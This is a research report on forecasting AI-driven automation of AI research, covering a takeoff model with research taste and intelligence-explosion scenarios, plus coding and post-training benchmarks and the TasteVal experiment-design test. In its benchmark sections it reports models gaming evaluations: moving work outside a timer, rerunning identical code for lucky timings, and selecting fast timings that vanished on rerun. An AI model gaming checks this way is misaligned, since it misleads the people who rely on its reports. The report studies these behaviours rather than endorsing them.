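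Research effort then raises algorithmic efficiency, A, which the developers call software efficiency. They model this with the Jones equation, so A improves at a speed of A^(1−β) × T × X, and its growth rate is T × X / A^β. Multiplying A by training compute gives effective compute, which is the training compute the company would need to match its best model using present-day methods. Effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its taste is, and these in turn affect research effort.

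### What automating all coding gains

With experiment compute fixed, coding labour can raise X only up to a cap, because ρ is negative and so the labour term in the formula shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The developers' 90 per cent interval for this cap, the speed of research with infinite coding labour, runs from 2 to 201 times the starting speed. The table applies the formula with caps at both ends of that interval and one near the middle.

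| Coding labour | Throughput if the cap is 2 | Throughput if the cap is 20 | Throughput if the cap is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1.4 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 201 |

With the middle cap, the first hundredfold increase in coding labour roughly doubles throughput, and the next hundredfold increase doesn't quite double it again. Even with a cap of 201, 10,000 times as much coding labour increases throughput less than ninefold.

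The gain in speed also fades. In the developers' median case β is 0.315, so each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 20 per cent if nothing else changes. If throughput rises 2.1 times and then stays there, growth is back to its old rate once efficiency has risen about elevenfold. (This β is far below the 1.01 that Chan and colleagues used, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the throughput formula already includes diminishing returns to people and chips.)

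### The automated coder milestone

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company at that point may still need people to decide what the AI should build.

The milestone replaced a more demanding one from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the group published in April 2025. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that would let a company use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 agents for each of its human research engineers. Each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition did not cover coming up with ideas or setting priorities, although Lifland and a co-forecaster expected the first such system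 to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company.

With median settings, the main *AI 2027* method gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the group's rebuilt model of December 2025 gave December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had omitted diminishing returns and had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up between the present and the milestone. Another year came from counting experiment compute, which the old model had left out. The rest came from revised estimates and slower expected growth in staff and chips.

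In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Forecasts for the Automated Coder have since moved earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

These dates originally depended on extrapolating METR's time horizon, and they are very sensitive to how that is done. The developers expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because they think AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that changing the single parameter for this effect could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It recommended using more direct measures such as uplift,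 which is how much more people produce with AI than without it.

In August the group made coding uplift its preferred measure. In the simplest version of the method, Kokotajlo estimates current coding uplift at 2 times, a gain of 1 over working without AI, and assumes that this gain doubles every five months. If the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. In the full model, the required uplift is 32, which would add less than four months.

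The developers found that uplift, time horizon and company revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

### The argument for a taste-only singularity

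The developers ask what would happen if, once AI does all the research, only its taste kept improving, with no more gains from coding or extra compute. They call the result a taste-only singularity if each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the one before. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that if software alone drives an intelligence explosion, taste will probably be the main cause.

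The argument starts from the observation that some researchers learn far more per experiment than others with similar brains, genes and years of experience. If such small differences between people produce such large differences in results, human research taste is probably far from the best possible, and minds only somewhat unlike ours could do much better. An early sketch of the argument put the very best researchers perhaps ten times above those at the 90th percentile.

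The developers chose a much smaller spread for the model, in which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. They assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each increase of one standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5.

They then assume that each time effective compute grows by a given factor, AI gains the same number of standard deviations on this scale, and so its taste rises by the same percentage. To estimate the rate in December 2025, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of other measures. In Lifland's median case, taste grows as effective compute to the power 0.248, so each doubling of effective compute raises taste by about 19 per cent. Moving from the median researcher's taste to the 99.9th percentile takes nearly eight doublings, or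 about 200 times as much effective compute.

Whether taste can then feed its own growth depends on whether it rises faster than ideas become scarce. Suppose AI already does all the research and the company's chips and experiment throughput stay fixed:

1. Efficiency doubles. Training compute hasn't changed, so effective compute doubles too.
2. The next AI model has better taste, by a factor of 2^0.248, or 1.19. Research effort rises by the same factor.
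3. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.315, or 1.24.
4. The new growth rate is 1.19/1.24, or about 95 per cent of the old one, so the next doubling of efficiency takes about 5 per cent longer.

At this rate taste doubles about once every four doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or 1.21, times as long as the one before, which agrees with the 20 per cent increase that the developers report for their median case. Better taste alone therefore prolongs progress but does not accelerate it. If the exponent for taste were above 0.315, each doubling would take less time than the last.

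Lifland's median is close enough to the threshold that small changes in the estimates matter. In 38 per cent of the simulations with Lifland's December ranges, successive doublings got faster. In 17 per cent, each took no more than about 70 per cent as long as the last, roughly the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, after early results from an evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised the estimated rate at which AI climbs the scale from 2.1 to 2.3, and the gap between top and median researchers from 3.7 times to 4. Kokotajlo, who built the model with Lifland, was already using 3 for the rate and about 4 for the gap. With everything else at Lifland's December values, Lifland's new estimates give a taste exponent of about 0.29, just short of the threshold at which taste alone would accelerate progress, and Kokotajlo's give about 0.38, which is above it.

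In August, the developers also began to simulate the training run that puts a software improvement into use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead judged that unknown steps that can't run in parallel might also slow progress. Halstead therefore gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top human experts at almost everything.

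A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence within a few years, because the simulated company keeps getting more chips and still benefits somewhat from better coding. Lifland's December version gave a 43 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence less than three years after the Automated Coder. His own forecast was 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out faster progress in designing and making hardware.

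### Objections and the developers' replies

The model averages the taste of a company's researchers to get one number for the company. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. When AI reaches the taste of the median researcher, the company's average taste rises by only about 12 per cent. When AI matches the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the average is three times higher than that.

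Critics object that averaging research taste across a company understates the influence of its best people. If 3 people in 1,000 have 3.7 times the median taste, they account for about 1 per cent of the company's total taste. But those people often choose the direction that everyone else works on, so they may matter far more. The company would then gain less than the model implies from replacing weak researchers with AI, and more from AI that overtakes the best few. One of the model's developers replied that they had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. An accurate version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls.

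The same developer acknowledged that the model leaves out ways in which human and AI judgement could complement each other. In the model, an AI with worse taste than a researcher adds nothing to that researcher's taste. In practice, a mediocre AI might notice a flaw in an experiment that a good researcher missed. This omission probably makes the model too pessimistic about the years before AI overtakes the best researchers. It matters less afterwards, unless people keep noticing things that AI misses.

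Another objection is that a company short of experiment compute could move chips from other uses, such as serving customers. In the throughput formula with a cap of 20, doubling experiment compute would raise throughput by about 32 per cent at first, and by up to 57 per cent once coding labour was abundant. That gain is useful, but the company can't keep repeating it because it would run out of chips to move. The developers agree that their fixed shares are probably not the best ones. They say the best split is complicated to choose, partly because a training run uses the methods available when it starts, so the company has to weigh the length of the run against experiments that could improve the next one.

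The throughput formula also relies on estimates of what human researchers would do with ten times the compute or unlimited coding help. AI researchers might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, or coordinate better than people do. The developers agreed that the model should at least apply different penalties for parallel work by AI than for parallel work by people.

The assumptions about taste are the hardest to check. Nine standard deviations above the median would mean taste about 50 times the median, and no known researcher has taste that good. The developers replied that the model also limits how far taste can rise, and that they intend the steady-percentage rule mainly for the human range. They supported the rule with a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the field as in the middle. The survey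 is very small and can't show whether the pattern continues beyond the best human.

Taste may also depend on experiments more than the model allows. In the model, the taste of AI depends only on effective compute. On one view, though, taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers learn from past experiments, and these rules go out of date as the field moves on. A company would then need a steady supply of new experiments just to keep its taste from getting worse, so a shortage of chips would limit taste as well as throughput. One partial answer is that AI can learn from far more experiments than a person can. For example, a company could train an AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of past experiments.

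Coding and taste could be two ends of one range that runs from small tasks to large ones, rather than separate skills. AI would then improve at both together. Kokotajlo expects something close to this, and guesses that taste will be improving a lot by the time AI agents speed up coding tenfold. METR forecasts automation without separating the two, which avoids having to estimate taste. But a model built that way can't show whether coding or judgement caused an acceleration.

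For most of the model's history, its developers and a few other experts used their judgement to estimate its values for taste. Jaffe and Sherburn, with design help from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, built TasteVal partly to replace these guesses with measurements. When they put their measured growth rate into the model with Kokotajlo's other August estimates, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

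## Benchmarks of coding, engineering and optimisation to a fixed goal

To forecast a feedback loop, modellers need to know how good AI is at each component of research. Coding and experiment execution are the easiest components to measure, because test designers can fix the goal and the scoring method in advance. An AI agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) writes code and runs experiments until its score stops rising. Models have improved so fast at these tests that several no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

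### Tests that models have outgrown

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, reruns everything and checks whether it gets the published results. Its work is judged against the paper's results, not a human's score. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning they scored close to the highest mark possible given the benchmark's errors.

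Rerunning someone's code is much easier than rebuilding it from a description. The undated note *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a researcher who asks each new model to re-implement a paper whose original code was about 500 lines long. Models still pursued wrong explanations for bugs and misjudged whether the output looked right. The researcher expected them to overcome these problems within a year.

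Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025. In the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic reported speed-ups of 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5, 34-fold for Opus 4.6 and 52-fold for Mythos Preview. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

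Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much waste the starting code contains. The figure is more useful for comparing models, and by that measure performance doubled about four times in eleven months. But if the original run took an hour, going from a 34-fold to a 52-fold speed-up would save only 37 more seconds, cutting the run from 106 seconds to 69.

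The human comparison also stops at eight hours, so this test doesn't show what a researcher would reach in a month. Other tests in the same suite use longer comparisons. On one that involves writing fast kernels, Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. Mythos Preview missed the 40-hour mark only on the task of writing a compiler for a new language, where it passed 77 per cent of the harder checks and needed 90. Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer show that a model falls short.

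Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On the kernel task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. That difference is larger than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the standard scaffold.

In some runs of the speed test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the real work into it, so the timer measured almost nothing. Anthropic excluded these runs from the scores. On a separate optimisation job for a user, the same model finished and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in the hope of getting a faster time by chance.

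Success on the suite hasn't led to models replacing people. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

### PostTrainBench

Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a raw model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark, but no starting code or training data. Four raw models were each paired with seven target benchmarks, for 28 tasks. A separate AI judge looked for cheating, such as training on the test questions or swapping in a finished model. If an agent cheated, its run got the raw model's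 score.

For the human comparison, Rank and colleagues used the assistants that companies had built from the same raw models. These assistants scored 51.1 on average. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the raw models. Most of that gain was possible without any training, since the raw models scored 18.1 when given a few worked examples in the prompt.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach a base model to write short Python functions. It filtered out likely test questions and started training on about 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours. That training run timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, and used its last 48 minutes on a third training run. The base model's score rose from 0 to 37 per cent, for $4.62 in model fees. The agent's coding and repairs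 were competent, but it could have used the whole ten hours if it had estimated the training time first.

Newer models have closed much of the distance to the official assistants. A later summary of *PostTrainBench*, for the ICML 2026 conference, gives agents a score of about 28. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for one of the four raw models. The raw model scored 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 36.5 and the official assistant 44.8, so GPT-5.6 Sol covered 79 per cent of the distance from the raw model to the official assistant. Opus 4.6 had covered 36 per cent, but that figure is an average over all four raw models.

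The results behind the average differ widely by target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5 on function calling (producing an exact command for a software tool), against 84 for the official assistant, but 13.6 on creative writing, against 49.2. An agent can check thousands of function-calling examples automatically because each call is either right or wrong, but there is no such check for a story.

The agents were at a disadvantage in the comparison with official assistants because they had ten GPU hours, while companies use thousands for post-training. But the agents had an easier goal, since each worked on a single target and companies want one assistant that is good at everything.

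*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents far more compute, up to 1,000 GPU hours each, and compared their models with NVIDIA's official version on 12 benchmarks. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained closed a median of 76 per cent of the gap to the official version. Agents that used more GPU hours did not tend to make more progress on the benchmarks (the correlation was −0.01). Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU hours, and people preferred its model to two whose agents had used about 1,000. Ten agents are too few to support general conclusions about compute, but at this scale how an agent used its GPU hours evidently mattered more than how many it used.

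GPU jobs still limit how fast agents can work. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day post-training campaign in which agents spent 87 per cent of their session time waiting for jobs and 3.6 per cent reasoning. The GPUs cost about $10,800 and the agents' inference about $1,000. Instant reasoning would have shortened the sessions by less than 4 per cent, whereas agents that needed half as many jobs might have nearly halved them.

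Higher scores don't always mean a better underlying model. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by adding structure, such as fixed workflows for planning, preparing data and logging. Its own method generates large numbers of similar tasks for training the agents themselves. A model trained this way may improve more on PostTrainBench than at engineering in general.

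### NanoGPT and the expenditure horizon

The NanoGPT speedrun starts from code that people have already worked hard to improve, whereas most tests start from unpolished code. In this public competition, volunteers train a small language model to a fixed error on eight H100 GPUs as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 successive records.

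An April analysis by METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how obvious each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a library or tuning a setting, accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. Deeper ideas appeared throughout, including Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Four records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and all four used shallow to moderate ideas. Recent human records often did too, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One of the agents noticed that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed.

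In July, METR (2026) proposed a way to compare people and agents on problems like this one. It plots the progress of each against money spent, including the cost of experiments. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first estimated how much human labour a speed-up takes. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8 per cent speed-up. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for all the records and settled on 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent of speed-up. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed, and one of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

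METR started six AI models from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final code, because the models had only selected timings that happened to be fast. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, as much as one or two human records.

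The expenditure horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3 per cent, the same as a person would for that money at $2,500 per 1 per cent. The horizon depends heavily on the human cost. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if a 1 per cent gain by a person costs $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR concluded that agents working alone had not had dramatic effects on NanoGPT, where people had put in work worth roughly $250,000.

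Oddly, the cost of a 1 per cent improvement by humans was also about the same when the record was three minutes as when it was a minute and a half. In the Jones model, this would put β near zero, meaning that ideas were not becoming harder to find. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range.

Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. OpenAI ran its own version of the task with one GPU and found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that the test does not show whether a model can carry out a frontier-scale training run. On four of the tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn built for TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts, and for less money, at every budget, so those tasks have no crossing point.

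Newer scores on NanoGPT itself are harder to trust. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning directly on the speedrun, rewarding them for reaching the target error sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models in a similar way. METR also found signs of leakage when it started agents from a much older record, since the models' training data included later solutions.

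### The apple-picking model

Agents made training code 52 times faster in one test and 1.5 per cent faster in another. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a way to explain both results. It compares possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A person can reach any apple but finds them slowly, while a robot finds apples quickly but can only reach the low ones.

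Let s be the share of apples within the robot's reach. The robot finds apples at rate r for each $1,000 spent on it, and the person at rate h. After spending y on the robot and x on the person (both in thousands of dollars):

apples left = s × e^(−ry − hx) + (1−s) × e^(−hx)

The first term counts the low apples, which both are picking. The second counts the high ones, which only the person can reach.

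Suppose the robot can reach 40 per cent of the apples, its rate is 1 and the person's is 0.1. The table gives the share of all apples picked for a given budget. In the last column, the budget goes to the robot until a person would pick more apples for the same money.

| Budget | Robot alone | Person alone | Robot first, then person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% | 35% |
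| $5,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% | 71% |

For $1,000, the robot picks far more apples than the person. The person catches up at about $5,100, which is the robot's expenditure horizon. But a buyer gets the most apples by switching from the robot to the person much earlier, at about $1,790, when the next dollar buys as many apples from either. By then the robot has picked a third of the tree, which a person would have charged about $4,050 to pick. Spending another $1,790 on the robot adds under 6 percentage points of the tree. So even if one agent is worth a week of a researcher's time, two agents may be worth less than two weeks.

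Anthropic's speed test belongs near the top of this table. Its starting code leaves plenty of room for improvement, and the human comparison ends after eight hours, or $1,200 at the wage METR assumes. On NanoGPT, people had already found most of the improvements at every level of difficulty before record 78. Agents had found some of the easy ones too, since at least one earlier record came from an AI system. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, showed the same pattern on research engineering tasks, with agents beating human experts at small budgets and falling behind at large ones.

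In this model, one generation of agents gives a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human rate. A self-improvement loop requires the apples each robot picks to help build a taller robot. Suppose a new model reaches 10 points higher up the tree and finds 10 points of new apples there. If those improvements help build a successor that reaches 8 points higher, the steps shrink to 8, 6.4 and 5.1 points, and the total gain levels off at about 50 points. If the apples at that height are 50% denser, the first step yields 15 points of apples, the successor reaches 12 points higher, and the steps grow. Whether agents can sustain the loop therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond their present reach, and nobody has measured that. Cunningham and Shetty expect many easy improvements in areas like prompting, where ideas are cheap to test, and few in pre-training, the initial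 and most expensive stage of building a model.

The paper presents the self-improvement version of its model as a proof of concept. This version leaves out experiment compute and AI that helps people instead of working alone. It also treats the set of possible improvements as fixed, although each human discovery can open new easy improvements for agents. The model fits the agents of early 2026 better than agents whose cost curves never cross the human one, because it predicts a crossing only while some improvements remain out of the agent's reach.

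### Where models still fail

Debugging is a good test of research engineering because a hidden bug can waste weeks of experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 41 real bugs and problems from the company's own research that had taken its experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 per cent, which matches 32 of the 41. This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement capability. The comparison favours the researchers, since the set contains only problems that somebody eventually solved. But as Chan and colleagues note, researchers can finish some of these tasks that the model can't.

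Code can also pass every check without being good enough to merge. METR asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun to review what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had produced. About 70 per cent of the ideas were good enough to merge, but these accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The usable speed-up was therefore about 0.9 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

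The rejected changes were mostly brittle. Opus 4.8, for example, let training run past its planned end and stop as soon as the error reached the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target. Both tricks are tuned so closely to this target that they would be of little use elsewhere. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how training data reaches the GPU, which the model found by studying its own timing logs. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help anyone training a different model.

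### What a fixed goal leaves out

These tests are strong evidence that AI keeps getting better at writing and running research code when it can measure success, and that it is already ahead of skilled people on short tasks. They are weaker evidence about experimental taste, even though agents choose their own experiments in most of them, because an agent with poor judgement can make up for it by trying many variants. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the NanoGPT code, and each training run uses roughly 50 cents' worth of GPU time. This approach would be far too expensive where a single run takes weeks on thousands of chips.

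These benchmarks show almost nothing about problem selection because of their design. METR lists what makes a problem suitable for measuring an expenditure horizon: a well-defined score, steady past progress and results that cost little to check. It acknowledges that this selection may overstate how useful agents are. A person who has found a research problem with all these properties has already done much of the work of choosing it. Anthropic says that its speed test fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, and that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

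The best evidence that the speedrun was worth working on is that developers outside the competition adopted Muon for far larger models. One of these models, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model.

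## TasteVal: a test of experiment design and interpretation

On the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying hundreds of variants at about 50 cents each. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, makes this approach much harder. The same AI system does the coding for every contestant and experiment compute is scarce, so a model does well only if it chooses informative experiments and reads the results correctly. Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste by the compute it saves, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half as many GPU hours has twice the expert's taste.

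### The same coder for people and models

The model under test takes the Researcher's role from the nine-language project, and Claude Opus 4.8 is the Coder in every run. The Coder doesn't know whether the Researcher is a person or a model. The Researcher can search the web, keep notes and watch the training curves, but the software blocks commands that would let it run experiments. A third AI system, the Liaison, answers the Researcher's questions about the Coder's progress. Each run has a budget of 40 GPU hours, as in the nine-language project, and idle time doesn't count.

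TasteVal has eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret because a model trained on the solutions would look more skilled than it is. They disclose only the topics, which include choosing text for pre-training, pre-training language models, adapting existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. The best possible score on each task is far above what an expert reaches, so stronger models still have room to improve. Because the details are secret, outsiders can't judge for themselves how closely the tasks resemble work at a large AI company.

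To set a human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. Each of 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 then attempted every task six times.

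This comparison somewhat favors people, because each model's result is an average over its attempts while the human result is the best of about three. But the experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. In their best runs, the monitor that reads experiment descriptions rejected about 6 of every 49, mostly because the experts had left out details. These rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system.

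### Measuring taste in GPU hours

If the expert uses all 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. This means the model's taste has the same effect as doubling the GPU's speed.

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the model did worse, its multiplier is the time the expert needed to reach that score divided by the model's whole time budget. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07 because the expert baseline took about 2.8 hours to reach the score o1 had after 40 hours.

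A second measure, the performance multiplier, places the final score on a scale where a deliberately simple solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1, regardless of how quickly the Researcher worked. If the model in the example continues after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5 on this scale, its performance multiplier is 1.5 and its compute multiplier is still 2.

Comparing every model directly with the experts works badly for very weak and very strong models. Any run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, however bad it is, and for a run that beats the expert's best score, only the time it took to reach that score counts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0. They then convert the results into expert units using models that they can measure against both the experts and the reference model. The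 conversion rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, which is one reason for the wide margins of error.

### Models overtake the experts

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
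| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the experts. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the experts' compute to the model's runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than this group of experts, by an uncertain margin. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 all include 1, which would mean equal compute. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. An AI auditor checked every run for cheating, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed its findings by hand. They found no cheating in the final submissions of these four models.

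A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by factors of ten or more, and the intervals reflect this variation. They omit uncertainty in the expert curves, which the calculation treats as exact. The experts' results varied a great deal, so a different group of 24 might have moved every multiplier up or down. Refusals matter less. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.25.

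Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single multiplier. From 2023 until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). They looked for a break at every possible release date instead of choosing one in advance, and a single steady trend fits the data clearly worse than one with a break. The break also appears under most changes to the method, but the evidence for it is weaker without the two newest models, when 82 per cent of resampled data sets still contain it. The fast trend covers less than a year, which is too short to tell whether it will last.

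The performance multiplier has no such break. It doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8).

### Why the two measures differ

The two trends can both be right because progress slows during a run. Suppose an expert's score is 0.70 after 10 GPU hours, 0.85 after 20 and 1.00 after 40, so each doubling of the hours adds 0.15. A researcher with twice the expert's taste makes the same progress in half the time, reaching 1.00 after 20 hours and 1.15 after 40. Doubling taste therefore raises the final score by only 15 per cent.

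This invented curve gives performance multipliers of 0.24 for GPT-4, 0.72 for GPT-5.2 and 1.18 for Opus 5.5, surprisingly close to the measured values of 0.22, 0.70 and 1.14. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, compute efficiency rose about eightfold and the final score rose 1.6-fold.

The measure to use depends on the question. Someone who wants the best possible small model after 40 hours should look at the final score, where the newest models are only slightly ahead of the experts. The compute multiplier is the right input for growth models that treat taste as a multiplier on experiments. But a high compute multiplier can come with only a small gain in the result, and finishing a research problem twice as fast has little value if there is little left to discover.

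### How models interpret results

Models beat the experts even though they read their results less carefully. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest results began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run. Later they ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training), so it had no good way to tell a small real gain from luck.

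This mistake gets worse as a researcher tries more changes. If a researcher tests ten changes that do nothing, the best of them will, on average, look better than the original by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the scores. A researcher who keeps that change will wrongly believe it helps and may build the next experiment on it.

Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Bundling makes it harder to stop an experiment halfway when an idea is clearly failing. Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one experiment per run, usually because of a bug, while the experts cancelled more than five in their best runs. The experts also followed the work more closely, asking the Liaison a median of 28 questions per run, compared with a median of 4 for the models that used it at all.

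Models have clearly become better at one part of interpretation, using results to decide what to try next. Older models such as o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution and improved little on it. After 30 GPU hours, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs were still improving, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's.

At the end, each Researcher must choose which submission to enter, knowing only the scores on one set of data. The weakest and strongest models lost the least from wrong choices, and those in between lost considerably more. Weak models may have had few good submissions to choose between, but the strongest had many, so their small losses are better evidence of judgement.

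Poor handling of noise probably does little harm in TasteVal, because its designers chose tasks with low-noise scoring. It could do much more harm at a company that measures success with a less reliable score or can do only one full-size run.

### Predicting what an experiment will find

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models can predict an experiment's result without running it. They used 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four of the tasks. For each one, they gave each model the task, the experiment's description, and the earlier experiments from the same run with their scores, and asked it to predict the experiment's score.

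They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. Guessing that the score will stay the same gives an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an identical experiment doesn't give an identical score. They estimated this minimum by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each. The best recent models have an error of about 0.41, roughly halfway between 0.61 and 0.21.

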